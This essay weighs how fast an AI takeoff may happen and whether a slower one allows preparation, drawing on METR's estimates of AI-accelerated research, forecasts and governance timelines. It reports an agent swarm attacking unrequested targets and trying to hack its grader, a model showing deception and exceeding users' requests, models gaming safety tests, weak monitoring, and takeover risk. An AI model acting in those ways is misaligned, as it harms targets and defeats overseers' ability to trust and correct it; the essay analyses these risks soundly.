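Driving comes closest to a success. Moravec described how an experimental vehicle, Navlab V, crossed the United States in October 1995, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop. Thirty years later, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but they still needed human help. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark. Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but at some they first requested human confirmation. The requests piled up, and stationary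 taxis blocked busy junctions. Waymo also pays people around $20 to go to a stuck car and, for example, close a door that a passenger left open.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who noticed the same paradox in the 1980s, predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If he is right, Moravec's fourth generation, which is supposed to plan and cook a dinner by 2040, will probably be late. Brooks first published this forecast in March 2025. He has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018 and reports that, on the whole, they were slightly too optimistic.

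Moravec had said he would be wrong if robots had a whole brain's computing power and still lacked some animal or human skill. Cheap hardware has now roughly reached his estimate of that power, and robots still lack many such skills. This doesn't yet refute him, because Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a thousand times higher than Moravec's figure, and software for new hardware takes time to write or train. But Moravec estimated that matching a lizard takes only 5,000 MIPS. Ordinary computers passed that level long ago, so a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the lack of housework robots.

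The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything and regards it as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on. His objection has some force here, because text was plentiful and cheap to collect, data from handling physical objects was not, and funding went to problems that had data. An investment boom in robots might again change the order in which machines gain abilities.

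One of Moravec's less famous predictions came true. Developers train language models on very large computers and then copy the finished models, much as he expected robot factories to do.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from Anthropic. The figures look inconsistent because they measure three different things: how much code the company writes, how fast its researchers work, and how fast its models improve.

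Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The timing of the rise is still informative. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models learned to work alone for longer.

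Estimating research output from the amount of code written requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure in several standard economic models, assuming that each line is as good as lines were before 2025. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Surveys give lower numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Respondents expected this multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. An experiment would be more convincing. METR tried to run one, but METR (2026) explained in February why the results had become unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which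 removed many of the people whom AI helps most. Participants who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took.

The best evidence on the models themselves is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

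That estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

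METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public with what it told METR. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, it said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of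 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The evidence for other companies is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers METR's result consistent with OpenAI's statements about itself, but the evidence for OpenAI relies on those statements.

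### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling in the rate of improvement implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate that speed-up.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. Suppose larger training runs and better software used to contribute equally to its growth, one unit each per year. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, doubling total growth from two units a year to four requires three units from software, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

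Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. With no extra experiments, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. She concludes that AI may now multiply researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

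By these estimates, when labour rises tenfold, software progress becomes two to three times as fast and the models improve twice as fast. Using the labour figure for the models would overstate their pace of improvement by a factor of five.

Cotra's tenfold figure depends on her formula. If researchers can replace experiments with labour more easily than she assumes, less extra labour would produce the same result. But if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate were right and extra labour achieved almost nothing without more experiments, AI could hardly have caused most of the acceleration by adding labour. METR's 80 per cent figure is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that severe, but weak evidence, because AI might also help by choosing better experiments and because METR's reasons for the figure are redacted.

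### A forecast built on METR's estimate

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80 per cent of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

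Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had not expected so large a speed-up. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines had barely moved, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Their main forecast is for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. They used several methods to estimate the date.

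| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| extend the growing speed-up per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

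Requiring the model to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved its predictions later. All the forecasters now consider 2027 the likely date, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would shift several dates together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, admitted that the modelling might contain mistakes, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed.

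Their forecast is mainly about the timeline, but it also implies a fast takeoff. If the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027 and AI surpasses top experts at almost everything before the year ends, going from one to the other takes months. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can sustain an explosion. Moravec expected robots to reach the human level in 2040.

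### Growth and organisations

The world economy is still far from a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. His definition requires output to double over four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

Recent growth has been closer to 3 per cent a year, so doubling in four years would require growth about six times as fast.

This makes it hard for a very early takeoff to count as slow. Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, and the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029. For output to double over the four years before that, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test unless the economy takes several more years to respond.

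In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take time to spread through the economy, even when its abilities improve quickly, because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity substantially because factories had to reorganise around it.

Organisations may also have good reason to wait, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and most jobs include messier ones. Epoch AI tested six leading models on real work from its own staff in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

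The slowness of organisations is a better argument against sudden economic change than against a sudden takeoff. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, but an AI company can use one in its own research the day it is ready. Good's loop could run inside a few such companies while other organisations were still adapting. Its early results might then surprise people who had been watching productivity statistics.

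### What each side expected

Moravec and many people who predicted a sudden takeoff all expected cheap hardware, so its arrival doesn't favour either picture. The lack of a surge in economic growth doesn't either, because gradualists can point to how slowly organisations change, and Yudkowsky said long ago that dangerous progress might not show up in economic output. The lack of a surge is somewhat awkward for Christiano, who expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest systems exist.

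Moravec did better on research. AI was speeding up programmers and researchers well before it could replace them, much as he predicted. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month or even an hour. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the speed-up rose from a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in about six months, which is gradual by comparison, though AI is not yet great at improving itself. Hanson's view also has some support, because the top two models on Epoch's index in November came from different companies.

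The order in which abilities arrived counts against Moravec more than against the many gradualists whose forecasts didn't depend on it. He expected robots to spend decades learning in kitchens and factories before any of them could do research, with sales at each stage and time for people to adjust. Instead, machines learned to reason before they could do housework, and they don't need that physical practice to improve AI software. The physical trials that slowed his schedule therefore now mainly delay progress in robotics.

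If METR is roughly right, the size of the acceleration favours those who expected a short takeoff. But a single doubling is also compatible with steady growth at a faster rate, and no finite record can prove that runaway growth will follow. The next few measurements should be more informative than the last few. If AI's contribution is still about 1.7 in late 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been badly wrong, and Moravec's forecast of 2040 will seem more plausible than it does now.

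## Whether a slower transition makes preparation work

Moravec's pensions, taxes and built-in laws all assumed that people would have decades to adjust them. Many others who hope for a gradual takeoff also think that more time would make it safer. Their argument has three premises:

1. A gradual transition gives researchers weaker systems to study before dangerous ones exist.
2. What they learn from the weaker systems also holds for the stronger ones.
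3. Companies and governments act on what they learn in time.

The argument depends on all three premises. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The argument that a slower transition helps researchers prepare is strongest if progress is also continuous, because they then have time to learn from weaker versions of a dangerous machine. A fast but continuous takeoff still produces weaker versions, but researchers may have only days or weeks with each. If a slow takeoff happens in abrupt leaps, they may spend a decade with one machine and still learn little about the next.

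### Learning from weaker systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks weaker systems are worth studying only once they are strong enough to misbehave in interesting ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

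One of Amodei's examples is an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. Supporters of a gradual takeoff hope for small, clear failures like this one that people can survive and learn from.

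OpenAI caught another failure before release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

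If Amodei is right about 2023, some years of a slow transition are much more useful for preparation than others. Moravec's schedule gave people twenty years with robots at the level of lizards and mice, which would probably have taught them little about controlling a superhuman company. The most useful years are those when machines can already deceive and scheme a little but can't yet do great harm.

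Even then, researchers can study a flawed system and fail to see what is wrong with it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

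METR's October review of that report illustrates the difficulty. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

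The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. Anthropic had weaker systems to study, but the reviewers based this guess mainly on those systems' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

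### Whether the lessons still hold

Anthropic's risk report argues that the company's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable as long as each model differs only a little from the last, because developers then use similar training methods and can repeat the same tests. But the report also lists as a limitation that abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale.

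GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both views. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. Good behaviour therefore failed to carry over through a single minor upgrade. But the tests still worked on the new model, and OpenAI noticed the decline because it could compare both models on them.

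The METR reviewers' verdict on Anthropic will probably not last as long as those tests. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the verdict will no longer hold as the models get stronger. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that good behaviour today tells us much about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his forum name, evhub (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would even find it a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection or what a typical person would. But he remains very worried about later models. He wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so his worry did not depend on them.

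Lessons from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, partly because of how developers fix faults. Suppose a model has a hundred faults and the tests find ninety. Developers train those ninety away, and the next round of tests finds nothing, but ten faults remain that the tests can't detect. These may do little harm in a weak model, but a stronger one with the same ten could do far more. Extra time helps only if researchers spend it on tests that find the remaining faults, since repeating the old tests would only make researchers more confident.

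Paul Christiano has a similar worry. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The fear is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning is consistent with his long-held argument that AI progress would be continuous. In a continuous takeoff, weaker systems come before stronger ones, but people may learn too little from them, and the stronger ones may follow quickly.

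### How many laws fit into a takeoff

Governments also need time to act on what researchers learn. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to inspect such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

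Political attention can arrive much faster. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, and five weeks later its president testified to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But a hearing only informs lawmakers, who still have to agree on what to do.

| Process | Duration | In a forty-year takeoff | In a two-year takeoff | In a six-month takeoff |
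|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 5 years 3 months | 7 times in a row | 38 per cent of the way | 9 per cent of the way |
| US presidential term | 4 years | 10 terms | half a term | an eighth of a term |
| from METR's investigation to a Senate hearing | 5 weeks | more than 400 times | 20 times | 5 times |

Over a forty-year transition, a legislature could pass a law, watch how companies respond and replace it several times. Over two years it could hold many hearings, but a law that moved as slowly as the AI Act would have to be more than halfway to enforcement when the takeoff began in order to be enforced before it ended. Over six months, governments would mostly have to use the powers they already had.

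The amount of change during one policy cycle matters as much as the number of cycles. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings of ability above human level. In a forty-year takeoff, ability doubles every four years. By the time regulators get their powers, the machines are about 2.5 times as capable as when lawmakers started. In a two-year takeoff, ability doubles about every ten weeks. If lawmakers start when the takeoff begins, regulators get their powers more than three years after superintelligence arrives.

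Governments can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But governments already knew how to send people money. If researchers have not yet found out how to align a superhuman machine, companies will not be able to comply with an emergency law that requires it.

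The best evidence that people would act in time is that companies move faster than legislatures. OpenAI cancelled a major product before launch. Cotra notes that after the recent incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good results.

Such restraint may not last. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient offers little protection during a race. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026)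 contrasts Amodei's calls for a slowdown with METR's finding that his company's progress had doubled in speed.

Competition also keeps useful lessons from spreading. Anthropic had a sensible reason to redact parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed, because publishing a faster research method could make the race worse. But the redactions also prevent regulators and rival safety teams from examining much of the best evidence. METR's staff saw that evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

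More time doesn't guarantee action either. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. A forty-year takeoff would give people many more chances to act, but they could waste most of them.

### Losing influence without an alarm

Supporters of a gradual takeoff usually expect something to go visibly wrong, which would show people when to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any such warning. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions depend less and less on people and have less reason to serve them. People may still vote and shop, but they lose the bargaining power that made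 their votes and purchases count.

Each step in handing work over to machines can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that replaces its managers with cheaper and better machines gains an advantage, and its rivals must follow or lose business. A government that keeps slower human officials falls behind one that replaces them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competition might force such changes whether or not they make people better off in the long run.

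A slow pace may even hide the loss. Suppose a government replaces 5 per cent of its remaining human officials with machines every year. After forty years, people hold only 13 per cent of the original posts, but no single year's cut looked alarming. Making the same total cut in two years would mean replacing about 64 per cent of the remaining officials each year, which everyone would notice.

Moravec's plan would be vulnerable to this even if every company obeyed the law, because his pensioners would have no bargaining power as workers or investors. The Persian Gulf oil states, which he cited as a precedent, support the worry, since a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with its citizens than one funded by their taxes.

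A faster transition would be worse. If machines replaced people in two years, people would lose the same bargaining power and have far less time to protect themselves. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a poor argument for speeding up, but it is a good reason not to assume that a slow transition is safe by default, especially if people wait for a disaster before they act.

Another reply is that people can hand over work without handing over control. A shop owner can hire a manager who knows far more about retail and still fire them. If AI systems do what their users want, a whole society might keep control in the same way. The argument works for one shop but is less convincing for an economy, where each company's machines could serve it faithfully while competition pushes all the companies in a direction that almost nobody chose. Even the shop owner can fire the manager only as long as someone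 else could run the shop.

AI might also help people notice what is happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that it will improve forecasting and catch attempts at manipulation. The paper cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. An honest AI adviser could warn a parliament that its real influence was shrinking. But relying on such advisers also hands over influence, so people would still need a way to check them.

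Governments could also agree in advance to intervene if the share of income that people earn from work, or the share of official decisions that a person can still overturn, falls below a certain level. A slow transition makes this easier because statistics that take a year to collect remain useful. But governments would have to set the thresholds while people still had enough power to enforce them.

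Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow loss of control in which machines become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, while people gradually lose what they actually care about. He thought a more sudden failure might come later. A gradual transition could therefore weaken human institutions before they face a crisis they might once have handled.

### Preparing for a sudden takeoff

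If the takeoff is sudden, most of the useful work has to happen beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in March 2025, describes a century of technological progress happening in a decade and applies the same tenfold acceleration to past events. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

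This is dangerous because people don't speed up with the technology. It would be as if the last century had happened at its normal pace but everyone had been awake for only 100 minutes a day.

Some preparation beyond alignment can't wait for superintelligence, though one could object that all of it is pointless. A badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other plans irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than we can. Forethought accepts this objection for some tasks. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying more chemists to search for new drugs by hand.

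| Task | Leave it to later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| searching for new drugs by hand | yes | AI will soon overtake the early results |
| planning for advanced nanotechnology | mostly | it will probably arrive late |
| preventing a small group from seizing power | no | the group could use weaker AI before superintelligence exists |
| setting rules for autonomous weapons and space | no | governments are already setting precedents |
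| choosing and training the people in charge | no | elections, appointments and learning take years |
| agreeing to share power | no | a clear winner would have little reason to agree |
| making good AI advice available to governments | no | procurement rules and distrust take time to change |

Human power grabs illustrate the timing problem. A dictator or company executive with fairly capable AI might take control of a country before anyone builds an aligned superintelligence. After that, nobody else could ask the superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new ruler would control it.

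Agreements to share power have to come early for a different reason. While neither the United States nor China knows who will lead, both may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. If a government values resources by their square root, so that each additional amount matters less, and everything is worth 1, then a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 and a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Once one country has won, it can have everything, so the bargain no longer appeals to it. Even an early agreement may be hard to enforce, because the winner might be strong enough to break it.

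Some preparation lets AI help sooner. Researchers can collect good data for training AI on a neglected problem, and officials can change procurement rules that would keep them from using the best models. In a very fast takeoff, a few months' head start could determine whether AI can help with a problem before the problem arrives. Developers can also influence what kind of help people get, for instance by training AI advisers to question a politician's plans instead of offering flattery.

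Forethought admits that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's discoveries, however hard they tried. Detailed plans for particular inventions may therefore be less useful than general improvements, such as more competent leaders with advisers they trust. These improvements make preparation more robust but harder to judge, since nobody can easily tell in advance whether a government has become better at handling surprises.

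### More leverage or more chances

If takeoff is sudden, a larger share of all AI safety work happens before it begins. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety for five years before human-level AI arrives, and the same number continue until superintelligence. They do 91 per cent of the work before takeoff if takeoff lasts six months, 71 per cent if it lasts two years, and 11 per cent if it lasts forty years. Someone who wants their own efforts to matter might therefore concentrate on the sudden case, even if they think it less likely.

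If Yudkowsky is right and a single project pulls ahead, persuading that project to adopt a safeguard protects the whole world. In the gradual takeoff that Hanson expected, many companies in many countries advance together. A safeguard at one company does little to make the others safe, and there may be no single body that can impose a rule on everyone.

But early work helps only if it is right. People who prepare for a sudden takeoff must choose their methods before the most important machines exist, and they get little chance to correct a mistake. A gradual takeoff gives them more chances. Suppose each attempt to regulate AI has a 20 per cent chance of working, and a failed attempt does no lasting harm. If there is time for seven attempts, as in the forty-year case, the chance that at least one works is 79 per cent.

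That calculation is generous to the gradual case because it treats the attempts as independent, although a government that failed six times because of lobbying would probably fail the seventh time too. It also assumes that people keep enough influence to make a seventh attempt, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The leverage argument is a reason to prepare for a sudden takeoff, but a gradual one is still better for a society that doesn't yet know what works.

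AI could change this balance by doing most of the safety research. In a six-month takeoff, it might do more safety research than people have ever done. Early human work would still matter because it would determine what the AI investigates and whether anyone can check its answers. But if developers can't tell good safety research from work that merely looks good, producing more research won't help much.

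### Buying time

People can also try to make a takeoff slower. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation to limit the pace of AI development and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

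*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that a six-week pause is a very substantial delay. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead.

Anthropic's delay of one training run from November to January may reduce its lead much more than it postpones danger. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving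 their methods with existing models, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

Two or three days is only 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks, but the estimate covers only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic also wanted six more weeks of security and alignment work before it began training. If that work prevents a theft or removes a serious fault, the delay will have been worthwhile even though dangerous AI arrives almost as soon, but nobody has estimated how likely that is.

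A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every new model. Amodei proposes that for the first 60 to 90 days, companies should be barred from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. In terms of Ord's generation times, the waiting period sets a minimum time before each new model can help build the next. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

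| Measure | Delay until a superhuman AI researcher | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain. In the estimates for the longer waiting period, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

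Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he needs to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most twelve weeks. Lifland's estimates are lower, presumably because older models can keep doing research during each wait.

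In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Even the longer waiting period, five months, is less than half of the shorter figure. Regulators could lengthen the waiting period under his proposal, and companies could combine it with other measures, but the steps he has quantified would not provide the time he wants.

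Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up their work. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the lead allowed.

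Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would wait longer for its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The two men disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and whether China would agree to slow down. A lead of six to twelve months would cover much of the work if alignment takes a year or two, but no American company's current lead would be enough if it takes a decade.

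A long pause could also create a hardware overhang if factories kept making chips while developers stopped training. An agreement to stop training for several years would therefore probably have to limit the supply of chips too, or lift the restrictions gradually.
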